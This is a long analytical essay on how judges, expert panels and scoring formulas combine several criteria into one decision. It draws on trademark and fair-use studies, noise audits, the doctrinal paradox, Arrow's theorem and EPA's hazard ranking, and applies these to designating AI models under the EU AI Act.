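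Judges sometimes decided cases on unofficial criteria. The appeals court for New York had called the defendant's intent irrelevant, yet a finding of bad intent settled cases in its region as reliably as elsewhere. Across the 192 opinions, judges found bad intent in 67 and ruled for the plaintiff in 65 of those. A later study, *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, also identifies three leading criteria: similarity, closeness of products and actual confusion.

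Beebe doesn't think the judges are doing a bad job, because many of the criteria overlap and a judge who knows the two or three most informative ones loses little by ignoring the rest. He compares this with research on "fast and frugal" shortcuts, which found that people who rely on the best one or two clues can match or beat those who try to use everything. But the judge still has to write something about the remaining criteria.

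### The other criteria fall into line

To measure what judges do with the remaining criteria, Beebe gave each opinion a "stampede score", the share of criteria that favoured confusion minus the share that did not. It runs from +1, when every criterion favours confusion, to −1, when none does. In opinions on temporary bans that found confusion likely, the average was 0.71, and 28 of 78 opinions scored 1. Opinions that found no confusion were much less one-sided, with averages between about −0.4 and −0.5. Opinions were most one-sided when the judge found both bad intent and actual confusion. In 34 of those 49 opinions, every criterion favoured the plaintiff.

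Beebe explains this with a theory from Dan Simon, who studies legal decision-making. People begin with evidence that points both ways. As one conclusion starts to look better, they rate the evidence for it more highly and the evidence against it less highly, until the evidence as a whole seems consistent with that conclusion. On this theory, the shift happens before the decision and helps produce it. A judge could therefore sincerely believe that all eight criteria pointed the same way.

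The scores could also follow this pattern because the facts themselves go together. A company that sets out to copy a brand will usually pick a similar name for a similar product, so an honest judge would often find that all three criteria favor the same side. Beebe had only the judges' own ratings, which can't separate the two explanations. To do that, people who don't know who won would have to rate each criterion from the same evidence.

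The classification questions also don't show the order in which judges think. Beebe warns that little in the opinions suggests they worked through the criteria one at a time and stopped. A judge might form a hunch about the whole case and then rate similarity to match, and similarity would still "predict" the outcome 90% of the time. But in the 65 opinions that found the brands dissimilar, only about half of the other criteria went against the plaintiff. That counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which judges rate every criterion to match their hunch, because they would then probably have rated the other criteria against the plaintiff too.

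The difference between wins and losses has at least two plausible causes. Companies rarely sue unless they expect to win on a few criteria, so even losing plaintiffs have some criteria in their favor. Judges may also look for extra support before ordering a firm to drop its brand, because that is more drastic than leaving things alone and the firm may appeal. An AI Act designation is also an intervention that the company can challenge in court. If the Commission looks for extra support in the same way, a decision in which all seven criteria point to yes would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the later ratings may have followed from the earlier ones.

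The sample is also limited to disputes that produced a written opinion, and it excludes counterfeiting cases, where the criteria would probably agree.

### Copyright judges admit when a criterion points the other way

Copyright law has a shorter list. When a person who copied a work without permission defends the copying as "fair use", judges must consider four criteria: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the person took, and the effect on its market. Beebe (2008), in *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005*, examined 306 opinions. His 2020 update extends the period to 2019 and covers 579 opinions from 435 cases.

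Again a minority of the criteria mattered most. Among opinions that reached a definite answer and survived any appeal, Beebe found that the defence failed in 166 of the 169 where the market criterion went against fair use, and succeeded in 145 of the 154 where it favoured fair use. The purpose criterion matched the result almost as often. The nature of the work was only weakly connected with the result.

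It is harder to tell which of the two leading criteria influences the outcome more, because judges reached the same finding on both in 72.5% of all opinions. The two findings pointed in opposite directions in only 44 opinions, where the outcome followed the market criterion half the time and the purpose criterion 36% of the time. Beebe also argues that judges use the market criterion to combine their thinking on the other three. If so, the finding on that criterion would match the outcome almost by construction. An AI company's finding on "overall capability" could correlate with its final answer for the same reason.

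The copyright judges often acknowledged criteria that went against their decision. Judges who found a use "transformative", meaning roughly that it gave the work a new purpose or meaning, nearly always accepted the fair use defence, but their average score was equivalent to three criteria in favour and one against. Such uses often borrow heavily from creative works, and the judges acknowledged that this counts against fair use on the other two criteria. So a long written explanation does not always mean that the judge has made the criteria agree with the decision. It may help that copyright law has familiar situations in which a good defence loses on a particular criterion, so a judge can admit the loss without weakening the decision.

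Courts deciding fair use cases may consider criteria beyond the four listed, but they have come to do so less often. Until 2005, about 17% of opinions considered something else, and from 2006 to 2019 fewer than 5% did. Even if the Commission may lawfully add an eighth criterion to the AI Act's seven, officials may well stop looking beyond the seven once they have a routine.

### Different judges, different answers

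Two judges can apply the same few criteria to a case and still disagree, but court statistics give only rough evidence of this. In the trademark study, plaintiffs won 37% of the time in New York's region and 64% in the region that includes California, but those courts used different lists and heard different cases. Appeals give slightly better evidence, because several judges consider the same dispute. In the fair use data, appeals courts reversed the trial judge in 31% of their majority opinions, and 11% of those opinions drew a dissent. However, the losing side chooses whether to appeal, and judges on a panel confer before they vote.

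When courts assign cases at random, each judge should get a similar mix over many cases, so their decisions can be compared. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021), an extract from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a study of randomly assigned American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant's chances clearly depended on who heard the case, although these extremes exaggerate the typical gap between judges.

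#### The noise audit

The most direct way to test consistency is to give several people the same file. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) call this a noise audit in *Noise*, an article that preceded the book. They ran one at each of two financial companies, using realistic cases written by managers. On a single day, about 70 professionals at one company and 50 at the other each spent half the day putting a dollar value on two to four cases. The organisers did not tell them that the exercise was about consistency.

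For each pair of people, the researchers divided the difference between the two values by their average:

noise index = |*a* − *b*| / ((*a* + *b*) / 2)

Values of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50%. Executives expected 5% to 10%. Across all pairs and cases, the index averaged 48% at one company and 60% at the other. Experience did not seem to help, since the figures for people with five or more years in the job were 46% and 62%.

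The book reports an audit at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median gap was 55% for underwriters, who set prices, and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide payouts. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* gives the number of underwriters as 48 and illustrates the gap with premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk. Kahneman describes the cases as routine ones about insuring financial firms against fraud, in an interview reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). The 2016 article doesn't name its two companies, and this insurer may be one of them, so the book's and the article's results may not be independent.

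People also judge the same case differently at different times. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated on two different days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

#### From prices to yes or no

Because a designation is a yes or no, unlike an insurance premium, a regulator could measure noise by the chance that two randomly chosen assessors disagree. If a share *q* of a large group says yes, that chance is 2*q*(1 − *q*). It is 18% when nine in ten agree, 42% when seven in ten agree, and 50% when the group splits evenly.

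Noise in the underlying scores matters most near the cut-off. Suppose assessors score a model's risk with a noise index of 50%, and their scores are roughly bell-shaped. If the average score is 10% above the cut-off, about four in ten assessors will still score the model below it. If the average is 50% above, more than one in five will. AI assessors may well be less noisy than underwriters, so these percentages only show the effect of noise that large.

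An AI company could run the same kind of audit cheaply. OpenAI, for instance, could give one of its Capabilities Reports to a dozen qualified people and have each of them, without conferring, rate every test and then answer yes or no. In the Red List tests, assessors with a fixed rule still read the same evidence differently. Separate ratings would show whether the AI assessors had that problem or disagreed about weights, which a regulator would want to know.

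We can't answer this from published AI decisions, because they normally contain only one answer per model, reached by a group after discussion. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when it set some of its biology thresholds, and the spread of their answers would be a small noise audit. The shortage of frontier models is less of an obstacle than it seems, because AI assessors could judge invented or older models, just as the underwriters valued invented cases.

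### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book reviewing studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas for the same outcomes. The formulas generally did better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that when Meehl looked again about ten years later, he found only one study that favoured the experts, and that another psychologist promptly disputed it.

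The largest early meta-analysis, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl, a co-author of the meta-analysis, wrote in a preface that no more than 5% of the studies showed experts to be more accurate. The published results are a little less one-sided. Formulas did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis, and the formulas' average advantage was about 10%. In many studies the two were close. These results still favour the formula where it is cheaper, but its advantage is smaller than people sometimes claim.

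#### Ratings are the experts' strength

A formula needs someone to choose the criteria and usually someone to rate them. Dawes thinks experts are good at both but bad at combining the ratings. His best evidence is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated a set of features in each, and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' own ratings of the features did predict survival.

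This comparison slightly favors the formula, because a statistician can fit its weights to the known survival times. Dawes tested unfitted weights in his own study. Between 1964 and 1967 the University of Oregon's psychology department admitted 111 graduate students, whom the faculty later rated from 1 to 5. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from test scores, previous grades and the selectivity of each student's earlier college. A correlation of 1 between the predictions and the ratings would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

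- The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones.
- A formula with statistically fitted weights, tested on students it had not been fitted to, reached 0.38.
- A formula that gave the three criteria equal weight reached 0.48.

The committee's figure could easily be off by a lot, because a change in the department's rating scale left only 23 students to base it on. All the students had also been admitted by the committee, so the data don't show whatever it achieved by rejecting weak applicants. The comparison between the two formulas is more reliable and more surprising.

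#### Hiring and admissions

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies. They included only studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcome from much the same information. In some studies the experts had more information than the formula. The average correlations with the outcome were:

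| Outcome | Formula | Overall assessment by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas' lead is large for job performance. It is negligible in the last row, where the experts' figure comes from only 161 students, and the faculty clearly beat the formula in one sample of 38 students. With the strictest correction for overfitted weights, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better than the formulas on any of them.

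#### Where experts hold their own

Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. When a rule missed fewer sick patients, it was usually because it sent more healthy ones for treatment or tests, so the difference was partly due to where the cut-off was set. Doctors who examine a patient may also notice things that a short rule leaves out, and they often learn within days whether the diagnosis was right. People who assess AI models may notice such things too, but they don't get such quick feedback on their judgments about catastrophic risks.

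The result was closer in bank lending. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios for each of 60 firms to judge which 30 would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right, and formulas that imitated each officer's own weights got 72%. But this result depended on how the ratios were coded. Some had a few extreme values, and after the psychologist Lewis Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated.

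### Why rough weights do well

Goldberg and others had already found that a formula built from an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert, even though it uses no information the expert lacks. The formula does better because it removes noise from the expert's judgments. Experts shift their weights from case to case, perhaps stressing past achievement for one candidate and the interview for another, and Kuncel and colleagues cite research which found that these shifts add almost no insight.

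If that is right, an expert's accuracy is roughly the product of three numbers:

accuracy ≈ *R* × *G* × *C*

*R* is how well the best possible weighting of the criteria predicts the outcome. *G* is how closely the expert's average weighting agrees with the best one, and *C* is how closely the expert sticks to that average. If *R* = 0.5, *G* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.7, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.32. A formula that uses the expert's average weights has the same *R* and *G* but a *C* of 1, so consistency alone raises accuracy to 0.45.

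Even arbitrary weights do well, so consistency is not the whole explanation. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reported that formulas with random weights beat expert judges in a variety of situations, provided each weight had the right sign. They also beat the formulas built from the judges. This worked because the criteria were correlated. If strong candidates tend to have both good grades and good test scores, it matters little which gets more weight.

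The five-criterion example with the invented AI models shows how much this depends on the correlation. One regulator gives all five criteria equal weight, and another gives capability half the weight and the others an eighth each. If the ratings on every criterion have the same spread, and every pair of criteria has a correlation of *r*, then

correlation between the two regulators' scores = √((1 + 4*r*) / (1.5625 + 3.4375*r*))

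The last column assumes that the scores have bell-shaped distributions and that each regulator designates the top half of the models.

| Correlation between criteria (*r*) | Correlation between scores | Models with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | about 9% |
| 0 | 0.80 | about 20% |
| −0.1 | 0.70 | about 25% |

The finding that weights hardly matter does not apply to every list. When criteria conflict, as they do for Models A and C but not for most university applicants, the weights determine the answer. Those are also the cases in which a regulator most needs help.

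The prediction studies also assume that a higher value on a criterion always points toward the same outcome. This holds for grades but not for the AI Act's types of input and output, which have no order. Equal weights worked at Oregon with three fairly distinct criteria, but three of the AI Act's seven criteria largely overlap.

A correlation also averages over all cases, so a formula could rank a hundred ordinary models better than any expert and still miss the one that is dangerous in an unusual way. Kahneman and colleagues favor formulas but would let managers override them in clear-cut cases. However, people who are allowed to override a formula may decide that too many cases are clear-cut.

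### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these studies checked predictions against outcomes, such as grades, bankruptcies or deaths. Some of the outcomes were themselves opinions, like the Oregon faculty's ratings, but they were available within a few years. For catastrophic AI risks, there are almost no comparable outcomes to check against. If a company designates a model as dangerous, adds safeguards and sees no disaster, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless.

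There are too few models with known outcomes to use fitted weights. Dawes says a formula needs 15 to 20 past cases per criterion before fitted weights beat equal ones. Seven criteria would therefore require 105 to 140 models with known outcomes, but Carey estimated that only around 25 models exceed the AI Act's computation threshold.

Dawes considered a mild version of the problem, in which a university wants to predict how fulfilled its graduates will be in their careers. Nobody can measure fulfilment well, and finding out would take twenty years. He suggests choosing criteria that very probably correlate positively with fulfilment and adding them up. He argues by analogy that simple sums did well wherever researchers could check them, so they should do reasonably well where nobody can. This is sensible for university admissions, but the argument is weaker for AI because the future harms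 may not resemble anything the criteria were chosen to detect.

Regulators can check some intermediate facts. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could attack hardened targets, and government tests later supported this. Over time, such checks can show whether an assessor judges capabilities well. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone will use a capability to cause harm, or how much harm would follow.

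Noise, the variation between judgments of the same case, can be measured without knowing the outcome. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at bullet holes after the target has been erased. Widely scattered shots can't all have been near the bullseye, but nobody can tell whether a tight cluster was. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but that answer may be wrong every time.

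Low consistency limits accuracy. If two readings of the same case have a correlation of *c*, and their errors are independent, then neither can have a correlation above √*c* with the truth. Kahneman and colleagues cite pathologists whose two assessments of the same biopsies had a correlation of 0.61, which limits a single assessment's correlation with the truth to about 0.78. With yes-or-no answers, if twelve assessors split eight to four on whether a model has crossed a threshold, at least four of them are wrong.

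## When a panel's votes on the criteria contradict its vote on the outcome

When assessors disagree, a panel can vote, but it first has to decide what to vote on. Suppose a regulator designates a model only if its capability and reach are both high, and three panel members answer as follows.

| | Capability high? | Reach high? | Designate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
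| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member has applied the rule correctly, yet the panel finds each criterion met by two votes to one and rejects designation by the same margin. The panel would therefore designate the model if it voted on the criteria and applied the rule to the results, but not if it voted directly on designation.

### From courts to expert panels

The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in appeals courts, where several judges decide a case together. They complained that theories of judging ignored the fact that judges decide as a group (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986). The problem's usual name, the doctrinal paradox, comes from a 1992 article by Kornhauser, according to *The doctrinal paradox* (2018). The standard example is a contract lawsuit, which the plaintiff wins only if there was a valid contract and the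 defendant broke it. Three judges can split on those two questions exactly as the panel members did.

With more criteria, the contradiction can be more extreme. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase even though each condition passes by two votes to one.

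Nobody knows how often real panels contradict themselves in this way. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) found almost no earlier work on the question. If three members voted on two criteria by tossing coins, a contradiction would occur 9% of the time. It could be far more common in a large panel. If 60% of the members accept each criterion, independently of the other, only 36% accept both, so the majority accepts each criterion but rejects the outcome. The contradiction becomes rarer when the same people tend to accept both criteria, as they might if a general impression of the model influences all their ratings.

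In August 2023, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came close to contradicting itself on a device that treats high blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidneys. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) reports that the panel voted 13 to 0 that the device was safe and 7 to 6 that it was effective, but 7 to 6 against the view that its benefits outweighed its risks, with the chair casting the deciding vote on that last question. These votes don't strictly contradict each other, because a member could consistently think that a device works and is safe but helps too little to be worth any risk. The FDA approved the device that November.

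The strict paradox arises only if a fixed rule determines the outcome from the criteria, and the AI Act has no such rule for its seven criteria. A panel that voted on each criterion would have seven findings but no outcome, unless it also voted on how to combine them.

### Why a cleverer voting procedure does not help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns the members' answers into a set of answers for the whole panel, and asked it to meet three conditions:

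- It works for every combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent.
- It counts all members equally.
- It treats all questions alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same answer.

The panel's answers must also be rational, meaning that the panel answers every question, never accepts both a statement and its opposite, and accepts whatever follows from its other answers. No procedure can meet all of these conditions when the questions include whether each of two criteria is met and whether both are.

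The opening table shows why. Two members accept "capability is high", two accept "reach is high", and two accept "they are not both high". A procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the panel contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the panel must accept "both are high", because it has to answer every question. But that implies "capability is high", which it rejected.

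The same argument works for larger panels with an odd number of members. Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both criteria and one who rejects both, keeps support for the three statements equal. An even-numbered panel can split equally on whether both criteria are met, and a rule that treats statements equally must then accept both "yes" and "no" or reject both.

The first two conditions are hard to give up in a panel of equals. List and Pettit concede that the third is demanding, and we have a good reason to drop it here. The decision to designate the model is supposed to depend on the panel's other answers, so it isn't obvious why the panel should decide it the same way as the others.

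### Which questions get priority

Voting on the criteria and voting on the outcome both drop the third condition by giving some questions priority. The panel could also mix the two. In the example, it might keep its votes on capability and designation but reverse its finding on reach. That would be consistent, but the panel would have to explain why it reversed that finding rather than another.

A panel can also let its chair decide, but then the members no longer have an equal say. Or it can discuss the case until the members can be placed in a single order, with the yeses at one end and the noes at the other on every question. If the number of members is odd, majority votes are then always consistent, because they match the opinions of the member in the middle. But discussion can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else.

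Requiring a large enough majority also prevents contradictions. With two criteria and an outcome, the panel would accept an answer only if more than two thirds of its members supported it. A consistent member can hold at most two of the three clashing opinions in the table, so all three can't have that much support. But some questions may get no answer. If designation required all seven of the AI Act's criteria, there would be eight questions, and each answer would need more than seven eighths of the votes, or at least 12 in a panel of 13.

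#### What happens to the reasons

A panel that votes on the criteria can give reasons that support its decision, and others can challenge those reasons one at a time. Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that supporters of deliberative democracy, who want public decisions to rest on openly debated reasons, therefore prefer this method. It would also suit the Commission, which must give reasons for a designation.

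A panel that votes only on the outcome reaches a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. Members may have used criteria that aren't on the list, as the trademark judges did with intent, and nobody would know. If the panel then explains its decision by publishing the majority opinion on each criterion, those opinions may contradict the decision.

The panel's reasons can still depend on how someone divides the questions. Suppose capability counts as high if a model is very good at either hacking or biology. One member thinks it is very good only at hacking, another only at biology, and a third at neither. If the panel votes directly on whether capability is high, the answer is yes by two to one. If it votes on hacking and biology separately, each fails by two to one, so capability doesn't count as high. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this instability, and it gives whoever writes the ballot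 some power over the result.

*The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) adds that people are sometimes surer of a conclusion than of their reasons for it. In its example, two thirds of a community think a restrictive abortion law is unjust, one third because of equality and one third because of autonomy. It would be odd to keep the law just because neither reason has a majority. An AI panel could likewise agree that a model is dangerous but disagree about how it would cause a disaster. This is a serious objection to voting on criteria when the list of dangers may be incomplete.

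#### Which vote is more often right

The usual tool for comparing accuracy is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, the 18th-century French mathematician. If each of *n* members is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half and *n* is odd and at least three, and their errors are independent, then a majority is right more often than any one member. Its chance of being right is

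*M* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. As the panel grows, *M* approaches 1.

Bovens and Rabinowicz apply this to two criteria that must both be met. If a model meets both, a panel that votes on the criteria correctly says yes with probability *M*². When the panel votes on the outcome, each member says yes only after accepting both criteria. A member who makes no mistakes does so with probability *p*², and two mistakes cannot produce a yes here, so *p*² replaces *p* in the formula. With members who are right about each criterion 70% of the time, the chances of a yes are:

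| What is true of the model | 3 members, criteria vote | 3 members, outcome vote | 11 members, criteria vote | 11 members, outcome vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria (yes is correct) | 61% | 49% | 85% | 47% |
| Meets only one (yes is wrong) | 17% | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Meets neither (yes is wrong) | 5% | 2% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

Each member recognises a dangerous model only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so adding members makes the outcome vote slightly worse at catching dangerous models. A very large panel would miss nearly all of them. Adding members has this effect whenever *p* is below about 0.71, the square root of one half.

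The direction of the difference doesn't depend on these numbers. When designation requires both criteria, a yes in the outcome vote guarantees a yes in the criteria vote, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out. Voting on the criteria therefore never produces more missed yeses or fewer false yeses than voting on the outcome. If either criterion is enough for designation, the reverse is true, as in the hacking and biology example.

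Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the criteria vote is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. The outcome vote can be right more often overall when the panel is small, its members are not very competent, or few cases meet both criteria, because members can reach the right answer by mistake. For example, if a model has high capability but low reach, a member who misjudges both still correctly votes no.

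Overall accuracy can be a poor guide for a regulator, though. If one model in ten meets each criterion, and the criteria are independent, the 11-member panel gives the correct answer about 99% of the time with an outcome vote and 98% with a criteria vote. But the outcome vote misses more than half of the models that meet both criteria. In this example, the criteria vote is better if missing a model that meets both is more than about four times as bad as wrongly saying yes to one that doesn't.

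These calculations assume that members' errors are independent, which is doubtful when everyone reads the same test report. They also assume that members don't consider how the others will vote. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study members who share a goal and do consider this. Such a member might vote to designate even when slightly doubtful, knowing that the panel tends to be too cautious. Voting on the criteria can still do at least as well as voting on the outcome, because members could imitate an outcome vote by agreeing on one set of answers that leads to a yes and another that leads to a no. In large panels, though, the advantage of voting on the criteria nearly always becomes marginal. The outcome vote therefore does poorly in the table partly because the members don't adjust for its weakness.

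A member can also vote yes despite considerable doubt. Someone who is 70% sure that each of two criteria is met, on unrelated grounds, should be only 49% sure that both are. If every member feels this way, the panel could vote unanimously for each criterion and unanimously against designation without any member being inconsistent. Kornhauser and Sager use a similar example to argue that neither voting on the criteria nor voting on the outcome is always more accurate. The ballot would need to state how sure members must be to vote yes on each criterion and on designation.

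#### Voting against one's own findings

Voting on the criteria gives members a reason to misreport what they think. In the opening example, Member 2 accepts that capability is high but opposes designation. If she votes no on capability as well, that criterion fails and she gets the outcome she wants. If the panel voted directly on designation instead, she would gain nothing by lying.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, show that the risk of dishonest voting depends on what members care about. If they care only about getting each criterion right, perhaps because the findings will guide later cases, they have no reason to lie in a criteria vote. If they care only about the outcome, voting on the criteria can give the same result as voting on the outcome, because members who oppose designation can vote no on every criterion. The panel would then publish reasons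 that its members don't believe. Dietrich and List also prove that, for questions linked like these, if a procedure is safe from such manipulation, always gives complete and consistent answers, and allows every answer to change with the members' opinions, then one member must dictate the answers.

Publishing each member's votes might discourage dishonest votes on the criteria, because an expert who denies an obvious capability risks her reputation. It would help less with criteria on which experts can honestly disagree.

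In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that judges facing a paradox first discuss and vote on which method to use. They would have the judges consider whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. This is better than choosing the method by habit, but the vote on method comes too late if members already know how the others will vote on the case. Members 2 and 3 would both choose the outcome vote, because it gives them the no they want. A regulator would do better to fix the method before its panel sees the case.

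### The same problem inside one assessor's head

A single assessor can face much the same problem as a split panel, because her criteria can conflict. Suppose she knows only how three models rank on each criterion.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | D | E | F |
| Reach | E | F | D |
| Autonomy | F | D | E |

Model D ranks above model E on two of the three criteria, E ranks above model F on two, and F ranks above D on two. Going by the majority of criteria therefore doesn't identify a most dangerous model.

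The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that voters face a general version of this problem. With criteria in place of voters, the theorem covers any method that turns separate rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. No method meets all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- A model that ranks above another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
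- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two rank on each criterion, and not on any other model.
- No single criterion decides every comparison.

The philosopher Samir Okasha made this substitution for scientific theories, which scientists judge by criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had argued that scientists can reasonably weigh these criteria differently, so no single method of choosing is the right one. In *Theory choice and social choice*, Okasha (2011) raised the worse possibility that no acceptable method exists. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, proved a similar result for combining different kinds of evidence about one hypothesis. An AI company with benchmark scores, expert opinions and laboratory studies is closer to this situation. Lehtinen (2013) replied in *On the Impossibility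 of Amalgamating Evidence* that combining evidence differs from combining votes in important ways, and that the theorem draws attention to "irrelevant issues".

Okasha described a way around Arrow's theorem, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen. The theorem applies when the assessor has only rankings, and an assessor with richer information can avoid it. But measuring each criterion more precisely isn't enough. An assessor who knows every model's exact test score and number of users might still be stuck, because she also needs to know how many extra users matter as much as one extra point on the test, and the AI Act doesn't provide any such weights.

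An assessor can also use cruder comparisons. If "high" means the same level of concern on every criterion, she can compare models by their worst or median rating without adding anything up. She can also count the criteria each model meets, which treats meeting any one criterion as equal to meeting any other. The debate has moved in this direction, and *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) examines criteria that supply grades.

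The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle to designation than it first appears, because a regulator needs only a yes or no for each model and can use fixed thresholds, as the Red List does, without ranking the models. The problem returns if officials judge a model only by comparing it with others, which Article 51 encourages by tying the cut-off to the most advanced models. An official who knows only that a model is less capable than one rival and more widely used than another doesn't have enough information for a consistent overall ranking.

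### What a panel would have to publish

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the EU's scientific panel could each be using any of these methods. To tell which, outsiders would need to know:

- whether members vote, and on which questions
- whether the group derives its conclusion from its findings on the criteria or votes on it separately, and by what combination rule
- how large a majority each question needs, and how sure members must be to answer yes
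- whether the chair or anyone else can break a tie or overrule the members
- whether the group chose its method before it knew the members' opinions

Under OpenAI's framework, the chair makes the group's final decisions, which settles part of the fourth question. The framework doesn't specify whether the chair follows the members' findings on each test or their overall opinions.

If the group publishes its vote on each question, as the FDA did, readers can see whether the votes on the criteria contradict the vote on the outcome. If the group never votes on the outcome, the totals alone can hide a contradiction. For example, a two-to-one vote on both capability and reach could mean that two members accepted both criteria, or that only one did. To show which, the group would have to publish each member's answers side by side, without names if necessary.

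## Scoring formulas with a cut-off: banks, waste sites and AI models

Once a panel agrees on the inputs, a scoring formula gives only one answer, so the panel's conclusion cannot contradict its findings. American environmental officials and international bank supervisors have used such formulas for years, and researchers have proposed one for AI models.

| | Waste sites (US) | Global banks | AI models (EU study) |
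|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | scores for four routes by which contamination spreads | a bank's share of 13 measures, in five categories | results on four tests |
| Formula | square root of the average squared score | plain average of the five categories | weighted sum |
| Cut-off | 28.50 out of 100 | 130 out of 10,000 | the score of a chosen model |
| Origin of the cut-off | it put at least 400 sites on the first list | clusters in the banks' scores | the regulator's choice of model |

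### Waste sites: one severe problem can be enough

In 1980, after the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal in New York State, the US Congress passed the law known as Superfund. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list the waste sites that most needed attention, and named five factors to consider, including the population at risk and the threat to drinking water. Like the AI Act, it gave no weights for the factors. The agency hired a contractor to turn them into a formula, the Hazard Ranking System, and adopted it in 1982.

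The system scores four "pathways" by which contamination can reach people or nature: groundwater, surface water, soil and air. EPA now also counts vapours that seep up into buildings, as part of the soil pathway. For each pathway the assessor multiplies three numbers, as EPA's *Section 3*, a page of its training course, explains:

pathway score = likelihood of release × waste characteristics × targets / 82,500

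"Targets" are the people, resources and sensitive environments that the contamination could reach. The three numbers have maximums of 550, 100 and 150, so a pathway scores between 0 and 100. The site score is the root mean square of the four pathway scores:

site score = √((*S*₁² + *S*₂² + *S*₃² + *S*₄²) / 4)

Suppose a site scores 80 for groundwater and 0 on the other three pathways. Its site score is √(6,400 / 4), or 40, which is above the cut-off of 28.50, although its ordinary average is 20. A second site that scores 28 on all four pathways has a higher total, 112 against 80, but its site score is 28, so it does not qualify. Squaring gives high scores more weight, so the formula tends to rank sites with one severe problem above sites with several moderate ones. A site with only one contaminated pathway must score at least 57 on that pathway to qualify.

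A root-mean-square rule lies between an average and an "any" rule. It would raise the score of the invented Model A, the hacking specialist with few users, from an ordinary average of 2.0 to 2.6, above the cut-off of 2.5. Model B's score would hardly change, because its ratings are all similar.

Even the people who run a formula can misjudge how it works. In an example on its training page, EPA states that raising a pathway score from 50 to 60 adds 10 points to the site score. Under the formula, the increase is 5 points for a site with one contaminated pathway.

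#### Where 28.50 came from

Congress wanted at least 400 sites on the first list, and EPA's *Section 1* confirms that the agency set the cut-off score to meet that number. The first list, in 1983, had 406 sites, according to CLU-IN's *CERCLA, the NCP, HRS and the NPL*. The cut-off did not come from any estimate of danger, even though it looks precise.

The National Academies' 1994 review of the system, *EPA's Priority Setting*, found that 28.50 had no apparent meaning as a level of risk to health or the environment. The agency could have given it one in 1990, when it revised the formula. It scored 110 test sites with both versions, and the new scores tended to be lower, so fewer sites would reach the cut-off. Most states and companies that commented wanted a new cut-off that represented the same risk as the old one. The agency kept 28.50, partly because changing it would have caused legal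 and administrative problems.

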